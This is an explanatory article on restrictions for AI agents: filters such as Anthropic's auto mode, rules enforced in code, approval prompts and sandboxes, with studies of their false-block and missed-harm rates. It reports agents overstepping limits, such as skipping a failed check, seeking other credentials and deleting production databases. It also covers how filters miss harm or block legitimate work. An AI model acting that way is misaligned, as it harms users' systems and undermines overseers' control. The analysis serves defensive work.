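# Tighter Restrictions on AI Agents: What They Prevent and What They Cost

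## What restrictions on AI agents are and what they can cost

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. A restriction on an agent is anything that limits what it may do with those tools, from a sentence of instructions to an outright ban. Developers, companies and individual users impose restrictions to prevent harm such as deleted data, leaked passwords and unauthorised payments. Restrictions also hinder legitimate work, and they take money and attention to run. The size of these drawbacks has become a practical question since incidents in 2026 led developers to tighten restrictions.

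### What an agent does

On its own, a language model only produces text. When it writes a request to run a command or send a message, known as a tool call, the software around it carries out the request and returns the result. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes this as a cycle. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it needs from memory, proposes an action, runs the proposal through any checks, and executes it if it passes. The result changes both the agent's surroundings and its memory, and the cycle starts again.

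An agent's tools therefore limit what it can break. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so a coding agent is a fair example.

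Suppose an online shop cannot deploy a new release because the automated process that moves new code onto the live servers stops with an error. An engineer gives the problem to a coding agent with access to a shell (a program that runs typed commands), the repository that holds the shop's code and its history, and the cloud account through which the shop rents its servers and databases. Most of the agent's work is routine, such as reading logs, comparing the release with the last one that worked, editing a configuration file and retrying the deployment. But the same access would let it delete the live database, copy customer records to an outside service, or force the release through with the safety checks off.

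Agents have tried very similar things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of a filter for the company's coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. In one, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again without the check. In another, the agent met a login error and looked for other credentials instead of asking. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go past what the user wanted. It may mistake a shared resource for a disposable one. It may follow instructions that an outsider planted in a file or web page, an attack called prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own. Blocking the action works in all four cases, so the filter doesn't need to identify the motive.

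Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that an agent with access to live systems erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider. Nobody can step in that quickly, so a check has to come before the call runs.

The missing check is not always clear. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report on a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon disputes this and blames user error and misconfigured access controls, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident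 1442*. Narrower account permissions would have been the natural remedy if Amazon is right, but if the four people are right, requiring a person's approval before the deletion might have prevented the interruption.

### Where a restriction can sit

An agent's policy is the written statement of what it may and may not do. A policy must be enforced to have any effect, and the shop can enforce it in several places.

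- The engineer can write in the prompt that the agent must not touch the production database without asking. This makes a deletion there less likely, though nothing stops the command if the agent misreads the instruction or planted text overrides it.
- The model's developer can train it to refuse some requests whatever the prompt contains. A trained refusal would stop the agent from helping someone who asks it to hide a secret entrance in the shop's servers during the repair, unless a rewording of the request gets past the training.
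- A filter, often a second model, can examine each tool call before it runs and block those that look dangerous. It could stop a command that wipes the live environment even if nobody had thought to write a rule about that command.
- An enforced rule is ordinary code that the model cannot choose to ignore, such as a permission setting that rejects every deletion in the production account. It stops the deletions it covers every time, and it stops nothing that its author failed to foresee.
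- An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or denies one action. It stops a badly timed restart of the live servers, provided that the engineer reads the prompt and sees the problem.
- In a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, the agent works on a copy of the shop with no route to the live systems. It can wreck the copy without hurting a customer, but someone else has to carry the repair over to the real servers.
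- A ban or pause takes the agent off deployment work altogether. It stops all of the failures above, and the repair too.

Filters and enforced rules are guardrails, meaning that software around the model applies them to inputs, outputs or tool calls. Companies usually combine several restrictions, a strategy that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call defence in depth in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one such combination. Software first rejects any action that a deny rule covers, then lets through any that an allow rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. Where an action belongs depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. For the shop, reading logs is allowed, deleting backups is denied, and restarting the live servers goes to the engineer.

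The same requirement can also be both stated in the prompt and enforced in code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules enforced in code, points out that once code enforces a requirement, the prompt no longer needs it, and a shorter prompt may be easier for the model to follow. Leaving it in the prompt may still help, because the agent can then choose a permitted action from the start instead of running into an error.

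Even a good combination of restrictions can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes this criticism of access control and content filters in particular. The shop's agent might read customer records while it diagnoses the failure, and later email a summary of the problem to an outside supplier. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak customer data, and a permission setting that allows both steps allows the leak. The paper argues for checks that take the whole run into account. It is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the gap it describes is real. Anthropic's filter partly closes that gap because it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls together.

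### False blocks and missed harms

A restriction can err by stopping a harmless action, which is a false block, or by letting a harmful one through, which is a missed harm. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives. Anthropic measures them as two separate rates:

- false-block rate = harmless actions stopped ÷ all harmless actions
- missed-harm rate = harmful actions let through ÷ all harmful actions

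Either rate is trivial to bring to zero alone. A filter that blocks every tool call misses no harm and repairs no deployments.

Suppose the agent proposes 200 tool calls during the repair, 2 of which are harmful. A broad rule against anything that touches the cloud account blocks both, along with 60 harmless calls. Its missed-harm rate is 0 and its false-block rate is 60/198, or about 30%. A narrow rule against deletions blocks one harmful call and two harmless ones, for rates of 50% and about 1%. Even the narrow rule blocks two harmless calls for every harmful one, because harmless calls are so much more common.

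Deciding which rule is safer requires both error rates and an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does. If the call that the narrow rule missed would have erased the customer database, the broad rule is well worth a lost evening. If that call would only have left a stray test file on a server, and the stuck release contains a security fix, the broad rule leaves customers exposed for longer and has probably made things worse. False blocks can also lead users to turn a restriction off, and then it prevents nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers bypass the permission checks of the company's coding agent entirely.

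### Four kinds of cost

The most direct drawback of restrictions is that they prevent legitimate work. A ban on all changes to the production database prevents a disastrous deletion, but also the two-line correction that would have fixed the release. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM, 12 of whom described trade-offs between reducing risk and keeping the agent's performance. One said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Another developer's team had replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. A deployment agent built that way would repair the failures its designers foresaw and hand back the others. The interviews all come from one company, and the counts show how many developers raised a problem, not how much work they lost to it.

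Restrictions also require time, computing and upkeep. If the agent must ask before every file edit and every command, the engineer cannot start the repair and go to dinner. Anthropic gives much the same reason for building a filter as an alternative to constant prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the filter's overhead at a small number of extra tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per tool call. On several plans, Anthropic now pays for these tokens instead of charging users.

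Maintaining restrictions may cost more than running them. Among the IBM developers, 6 mentioned extra running costs, but 22 mentioned engineering costs, which continue after release because controls need maintenance as risks change. When the shop adds a new payment service, someone has to decide what the agent may do with it and update the rules or the sandbox to match. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, coarse categories of action block safe work, but fine ones become a burden to maintain. Still, many of the requirements in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* needed only simple code, such as a check on the values in a tool call, with little engineering effort or running cost.

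Restrictions on AI agents use up human attention, which rarely appears on a bill. The engineer can think carefully about three approval prompts, but thirty prompts about log files cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that sets in when people answer many prompts. The engineer may then click through the prompt about the database as quickly as the rest. False blocks also take attention, since someone has to read each one and work out whether the agent or the restriction was wrong. Kaptein and colleagues add that a company with many agents can generate more approval requests than its staff can meaningfully review.

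Finally, a restriction can produce displaced risk, which means the danger moves to another place, tool or person instead of going away. Suppose the shop takes away the agent's access to the cloud account. The engineer may then make the change by hand, using an administrator's password with nobody watching, or the agent may look for another way to finish the job. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated, though they argue this rather than measure it. The agent in Anthropic's log did roughly that when it responded to a login error by searching for other credentials. Anyone who counts only the blocked attempts at the original route will mistake displaced risk for a success.

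### Why a good test result may not carry over

Bengio and colleagues define a benchmark as a test of performance on a fixed set of tasks, and they describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in real use. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, yet they scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks. The study did not examine restrictions on agents, but a test of the shop's filter could have the same problem, because it would hold constant several things that change in real use.

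Test results may not hold in live use, partly because the tasks differ. A test might contain fifty failed deployments, with every harmful action labelled in advance. Live failures involve new services and odd configurations, and a harmless step there may resemble nothing in the test. The same agent can also take different steps on two runs of the same task. Ten of the 35 developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues said they struggled to assess risks, and one worried that controlled tests miss unexpected events in a live environment.

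Users also change over time. Unlike a scripted user, which answers the hundredth approval prompt as it answered the first, a real engineer gets tired or adds a broad exception to stop the prompts. Anthropic found that many of its users had set up such blanket permissions for convenience. Its filter now drops the broadest ones when it starts, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach it.

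The agent's alternatives are the easiest thing to overlook. A test that scores single actions ends when the filter blocks the deletion, which it records as a prevented harm. In the shop, the agent keeps working on a release that still will not deploy. Its next step may be a harmless fix or the same deletion through a different tool, and the test scores neither.

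## How a stricter filter trades missed harm for blocked work

A filter can usually, at best, estimate how likely a tool call is to be harmful, so someone has to decide how high that estimate must be before the filter blocks the call. A lower cut-off misses fewer harmful calls but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic has published enough about its own filter to show the size of both effects.

### When an action is worth blocking

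Suppose an action is harmful with probability p. If it runs and turns out to be harmful, it costs L. If the filter blocks it and it was harmless, the lost work costs C. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

- expected cost of allowing the action = p × L
- expected cost of blocking it = (1 − p) × C

Blocking is cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × C. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + L) > C, so the filter should block when

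p > C / (C + L)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general, in a form that also allows correct decisions to have costs. The rule can justify blocking an action that is probably fine. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The fraction on the right is the threshold, and a stricter filter has a lower threshold. The threshold depends only on how bad harm is relative to a false block. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if harm is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

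Suppose the online shop's deployment agent is repairing a stuck release, and a false block takes up five minutes of the engineer's time. A wrongly restarted test server takes 20 minutes to fix, so the threshold for blocking the restart is 5/25, or 20%. A wrongly deleted database takes four hours to restore from a backup, so the threshold for blocking the deletion is 5/245, or about 2%. If there is no backup and the shop would need 2,000 hours to rebuild its records, the threshold falls to about 1 in 24,000. A 1% suspicion of harm should therefore stop the deletion only if there is no backup.

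Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget k if later actions can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most k. A person would review any action that can't be undone within an acceptable budget before it runs.

The same mistake can also do more harm at one time than at another. A command that discards unsaved changes to the code does no damage if there are none, so Anthropic now gives its filter the state of the code repository before such a command runs. For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the company in effect set the threshold to zero by designing the filter never to approve them.

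Besides allowing or blocking a call, a system can ask a person about it. *CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that carry out long tasks, compares several ways of handling each call. For each one, it adds up the expected remaining harm, the computing required and the burden of interacting with a person, and the ideal choice has the lowest total. In the shop, asking the engineer about a deletion could be better than blocking it or letting it run.

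All of this depends on a good estimate of p. Elkan shows how to correct an estimate when harmful cases are rarer in live use than they were in a test. Suppose half the calls in a test were harmful, and the filter learned from them to give a certain kind of call a 90% chance of harm. If only 1 call in 1,000 is harmful in the shop, that chance should be about 0.9%. This assumes that harmful calls look the same in both places, and that harmless ones do too. If the call would delete a database that has a backup, the correction brings it below the 2% threshold, so the filter no longer blocks it.

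### How auto mode reviews a tool call

In March 2026, Anthropic launched auto mode, a filter that replaces constant approval prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's engineering account describes the following steps.

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, the software that records each change to the code.
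3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands and web requests. This is a language model that gives a single yes-or-no answer, under instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the fast filter flags a call, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. This slower check either confirms the block or releases the call.
5. A blocked call goes back to the agent as a denial, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

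The filter applies more than twenty rules about what to block, then checks whether the user authorised the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The filter receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the filter into a bad decision, and it removes tool outputs because attackers plant instructions there. However, the filter then cannot determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Anthropic also tested a version that received only the tool calls. It missed the least harm, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

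Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks (10,000 real calls) | Missed harm (52 real cases) | Missed harm (1,000 artificial leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check runs only on calls that the fast filter has flagged, so it can remove false blocks but cannot catch a harm that the fast filter missed. It released about 95% of the harmless calls that reached it and about 11% of the harmful ones. Even allowing for the small number of real cases, it separates harmless from harmful calls far better than chance.

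In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the filter treated the request as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the filter's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

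### What the stricter version would catch

Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 calls that reach the filter, and 10 of them are harmful. Applying Anthropic's rates gives these averages:

| | Harmful calls blocked (of 10) | Harmless calls blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 8.3 | 40 |

Dropping the slower check would catch about one more harmful call and add about 800 false blocks. That is worthwhile only if one harmful call does more harm than roughly 780 false blocks. At five minutes each, 780 false blocks would take up 65 hours of the engineer's time. Losing a database with no backup is far worse than losing 65 hours, but a needless restart of a test server is much less serious. It would make sense to drop the slower check for irreversible deletions and keep it for everything else.

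The threshold rule gives the same answer. The slower check releases about 810 calls, of which about one is harmful, so a released call has a 0.13% chance of being harmful. Releasing those calls is right for any action whose threshold is higher than that.

The number of false blocks for each additional harmful call caught depends on how common harm is. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, the fast filter alone would catch about ten more of them with the same 800 or so extra false blocks, or 77 for each additional harmful call caught. A company whose agents often overstep therefore has good reason to run a stricter filter than one whose agents rarely do, even if both buy the same product.

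### Small error rates over a long run

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long task gives the filter many chances to be wrong. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

With the fast filter alone, the agent would face about 17 false blocks in the same run.

Errors are probably not independent. A filter that wrongly blocks one deployment command is likely to block similar ones, so false blocks should cluster in some runs. The payroll company Gusto, one of the customers Anthropic describes, sees at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions. That figure includes correct denials, and the sessions may be much shorter than 200 reviewed calls.

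If every false block ended the session, more than half of these 200-call runs would fail. Auto mode avoids this by letting the agent continue. According to Anthropic, a false block then leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. When the filter wrongly stops a command that would restart one of the shop's test servers, the agent might check the server's logs first and make a narrower request. Recovering this way makes C smaller in the threshold rule, which lowers the threshold. A company can therefore use a stricter filter if its agents recover well from denials.

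Letting the agent continue after a denial also lets it retry a harmful action. If the filter misses 17% of harmful calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three harmful attempts will get at least one through 43% of the time. The figure is probably lower when the attempts are similar, since the filter would tend to give them all the same verdict. The limit of three denials in a row is meant to address such repeated attempts.

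### Why ambiguous requests produce much worse figures

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode and found much higher error rates. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files or branches (parallel versions of the code). The requests varied in how vague they were, how many targets they might cover and how much was at stake. A fixed answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to touch for each request.

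The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 that were out of bounds, a missed-harm rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the filter never reviewed. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those were out of bounds. Anthropic's reason for exempting such edits makes sense for source code, but in this test the project folder also held files recording the state of live jobs and services. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the filter. For the 160 actions the filter reviewed, the missed-harm rate was still 70.3%, and the false-block rate rose to 31.9%.

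Ji and colleagues also used harder cases than Anthropic did. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two old jobs with similar names and different owners. Anthropic's 10,000 calls were ordinary work, most of it presumably easy to judge, and an employee had stopped its 52 harmful cases or someone had flagged them afterwards. Ji and colleagues say that their rates and Anthropic's are not directly comparable.

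The third reason is that the filter often had no access to the rule. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 143 out-of-bounds actions when newer versions of three coding agents ran the same 128 tasks. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything its tools had returned. This count is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' description of their answer key as a mechanical application of the text of each request.

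The filters still did badly, and none blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Claude Code missed 54% of out-of-bounds actions and wrongly blocked 37% of permitted ones. The corresponding rates were 93% and 10% for OpenAI's Codex, and 80% and 31% for Alibaba's Qwen Code. Missing rules do not entirely excuse these results, at least for auto mode, whose instructions treat anything the user did not authorise as off limits.

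The 81% figure reflects a real weakness, because users do write vague requests. But it measures how auto mode handles unstated limits, and is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in a normal week.

The test by Ji and colleagues also shows the effect of making a filter stricter as the stakes rise. Their requests were split evenly between low-impact systems and high-impact ones, such as production.

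| | Missed harm | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact systems | 88.1% | 9.2% |
| High-impact systems | 74.7% | 34.8% |

The threshold rule recommends blocking more readily on high-impact systems, but here the extra caution brought little benefit. False blocks nearly quadrupled, and about three-quarters of the forbidden actions still went through. Over the whole test, the agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks with no checks and 32.8% with auto mode.

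### Reducing both errors at once

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) proposed that any attempt to reduce missed harm must make a system less useful or less convenient. They tested filters for chatbot text, not agent actions, on models that have since been replaced by newer ones. In one comparison that fits their claim well, they asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason before judging a message. Its score on a set of attacks rose from 0.925 to 0.983, but its score on harmless messages that resemble harmful ones fell from 0.963 to 0.821, and each check took roughly three to four times as long.

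The paper's own results contradict this claim as a general law, though. One commercial filter beat another on all ten test sets and was also faster. The better filter came from Enkrypt AI, where Kumar and colleagues work, so the comparison deserves some caution. Moving a given filter's threshold always trades one kind of error for the other, but replacing the filter or giving it better information can reduce both.

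Yang and colleagues showed this by adding to each request a sentence stating its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain user and project. They then had the filters judge the same actions again.

| | Missed harm before | Missed harm after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
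| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope also helped the three agents, none of which attempted an out-of-bounds action when they repeated all the tasks. These results are a best case because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key. A real user would forget some limits and get others wrong.

Once the rules were clear, showing the filter tool outputs lowered missed harm from 9% to 2% across ten model settings. For commands that cancel a job by its number, where the owner's name appears only in an earlier output, missed harm fell from 60% to 4%. Auto mode hides tool outputs from its filter to protect against planted instructions, so these differences indicate how much more harm the filter can miss because of that protection. Yang and colleagues did not test whether planted text would have fooled the filters that saw tool outputs.

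Using a more capable model as Claude Code's filter did not make up for the missing rules. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model had refused to give any verdict in the slower check, which Claude Code treats as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

A filter may also lack information about what a command will do. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script that the filter never reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then reviews a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

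Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the others. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked only 1.0% of these twins, while filters that read only the text of a command tended to block both the dangerous version and its twin. Asking a model to predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while observing the effects reduced both. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of cases with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the others.

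Caper can only undo what happens inside its copy. It cannot take back an email or restore a database at a cloud provider, so it cuts off outside network access during the trial run. For the shop, this would help with a faulty build script but not with a deletion in the cloud account, where a mistake would do the most damage.

### What no filter can guarantee

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce every possible finite text and a policy that sorts those texts into forbidden and permitted. They prove that an error-free filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given text is forbidden.

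If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, a filter can be perfect by running it. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter can decide whether a text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and checking whether the filter blocks that prompt. The search always ends because the model can produce every text. A perfect filter therefore cannot exist without such an algorithm.

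If a policy is undecidable, every filter for it must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list and correct those errors to get an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. So a filter that misses no harm must block infinitely many permitted texts.

An algorithm can always check a program for banned phrases, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it would ever take a harmful action. Suppose we add a harmful action to the end of a harmless program. The new program does harm only if the original one finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will finish.

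This limit is real but narrower than it may sound. Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, although there is no general method for building it. The theorem also counts every text equally, however often it occurs. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that misses no harm and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It passes only the permitted texts among those that make up nearly all use. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why auto mode missed 17% of harmful actions, and it doesn't set a minimum for that rate.

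A filter with a low average error may still do badly against an attacker, who can look for the texts it gets wrong. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses by attackers, their success rate, and the smallest loss that a success causes. If 1 use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $100,000, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however well the filter works on everyone else.

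The result is more encouraging for agents than for chatbots. If a ban covers a specific action, such as deleting a production database, software that can see and block every action before it happens can enforce the ban perfectly. The software only has to recognise the next step, not predict what a program will do. This works only if someone can name the harmful actions in advance. It would not determine whether the user had agreed to a particular deletion, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging that kind of question.

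Amer and colleagues also argue, independently of the theorem, that a false block can cause harm, although people often treat it as a safe error that gives up a little convenience for protection. The blocked output may be a warning, a remedy or an unfamiliar method that someone needs to find a security hole. They offer these as possibilities and do not claim that any particular filter has done such damage. They want anyone who proposes a restriction to assess the harm it might cause as well as the harm it prevents.

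The threshold rule can account for this if C includes the harm a false block does as well as the time it wastes. If the shop's stuck release contains a security fix, and another night without it would do as much harm as a failed deployment, then C equals L, and the filter should block the deployment only if it is more likely than not to be harmful. If C included only the engineer's five minutes, the filter would block the deployment at a much lower probability of harm.

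## Rules enforced in code and refusals learned by the model

A filter estimates whether a tool call is harmful. An enforced rule instead uses code to check a fact, such as who owns a booking. A learned refusal relies on the judgement of the agent's own model, which may decline before it makes any call. Enforced rules interfere little with legitimate work when they require only what the task already requires. Learned refusals most hinder people whose honest work resembles an attack.

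### Turning a written rule into a check

Suppose an airline's policy says that customers may cancel only their own tickets. If this sentence appears only in the prompt, the agent has to remember it, look up the ticket's owner and compare the two names. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, the tool that cancels tickets originally took just a ticket number. The researchers added the customer's ID as a second input, which let ordinary code make the comparison. In outline:

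```
cancel_ticket(user_id, ticket_id):
    if user_id != owner_of(ticket_id):
        return "Rejected: this ticket belongs to another customer"
    cancel the ticket
```

The comparison runs after the agent's request and before the cancellation, so the agent cannot skip it. An agent could still pass the check by filling in the owner's ID, so the ID should come from the customer's login. Another rule in the study blocks every other tool until the customer has logged in.

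The researchers examined the policies of an airline service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 security and safety requirements, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple code.

The other requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented information and common sense. The airline agent, for instance, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot reliably detect what counts as asking. A cruder rule mentioned in the study blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but it would wrongly block a customer who writes "I want something for the delay".

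Rules of this kind suit agents with a narrow job. Only five of the 80 agent safety benchmarks the researchers reviewed stated checkable rules for everything the agent did, and all five tested specialised agents. The online shop's deployment agent is harder to cover because its shell accepts any command, and nobody can list all the harmful ones.

### What enforcement did to usefulness

The researchers ran agents with and without the checks, and the agent's prompt contained the full policy every time. They tested the medical assistant with both generic tools for sending web requests and a set of eight specific tools.

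| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke a rule without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks | p-value for task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| 50 airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 100 in-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| 300 medical, specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| 300 medical, generic tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |

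In 50 further medical tasks, a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. The agent broke a rule in 62% of runs with the specific tools and 78% with the generic ones. The study did not measure usefulness on these tasks.

With the checks in place, no run broke an enforceable rule. If the checks had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be below 1% in every comparison (p < 0.01). But zero violations were guaranteed, because the same code blocked and counted them. The informative results are how often agents broke rules they had been given and the finding that blocking these violations did not make the agents less useful.

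Task success rose in every comparison, but only two of the increases are statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the checks don't greatly reduce task success than that they improve it. With 50 airline tasks, it could easily have missed a small reduction.

Usefulness may have held up because the checks mostly stopped actions that would have made the agent fail the task anyway. Some of the simulated airline customers asked for refunds on non-refundable flights, and an agent that pays such a refund has failed the task. The check stops the payment and returns an error message naming the broken rule. Based on the transcripts, the researchers think agents often used these messages to find a permitted way to finish.

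### Guessing which actions are risky

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that blocks actions that look hard to reverse but has no information about what the task requires. Before the agent changes anything, the software searches for steps that would undo the change, using a list that a person wrote in advance. An exact reversal scores up to 1, a reversal that leaves a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an action that nothing can undo scores 0. A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The check blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if no complete way back exists.

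They tried POLAR with six agents on three kinds of customer service, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. The airline tasks came from the same benchmark as those in the study of enforced rules, but the agents were different. The table shows how POLAR changed the average task score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Airline score without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
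|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Four of the six agents did better on airline tasks, but only 8 of the 18 combinations improved. The two strongest agents scored lower in five of their six combinations, and GPT-OSS-120B's retail score fell by more than half. Two other guards in the experiment, one of them a second model that criticises the agent's plans, also lowered all of Qwen3.5-27B's scores, so the losses are not unique to POLAR.

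The problem is probably that an action can be both irreversible and correct. If a customer asks for a cancellation that nobody can undo, the agent should carry it out. In the threshold rule, reversibility helps estimate L, the harm a mistake would do, but not p, the probability that the action is a mistake. A weak agent makes so many mistakes that blocking its irreversible actions can still do more good than harm. A stronger agent's irreversible actions are more often correct, so the same policy blocks more good work.

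Kang and colleagues consider this kind of explanation possible but not established. They also stress that the task score does not measure prevented harm. POLAR might lower an agent's score and still be worth having if it stopped a few disastrous errors, but their experiment cannot show whether this is the case.

Another setting in the software requires the user to confirm an irreversible action. Confirmation would fit the threshold rule better than a veto, since the customer usually knows whether they want the cancellation. Kang and colleagues report comparative scores only for the veto.

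A guard can also interfere with some kinds of task more than others. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) compared several guards on an agent built on the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. DRIFT, which limits the agent's tools and separates out untrusted text, reduced successful attacks on one benchmark from 33% to 2%, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks there from 73% to 28%. On another benchmark, DRIFT reduced ordinary success only from 90% to 87%, and on coding tasks success rose. GuardAgent, which has a language model write the checks, reduced the share of coding problems solved from 63% to 39%. Le and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but that would not easily explain such large differences for a single guard.

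### Correcting a plan instead of blocking it

When a check finds a problem, the system can try to correct it instead of only stopping the work. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested correction on both written answers and tool calls. For written answers, a separate, safety-tuned model rewrote 426 that had scored too low on criteria including safety, privacy and fairness. This brought 97% of the answers up to standard, but their average usefulness, as judged by another model, fell by 22.3%.

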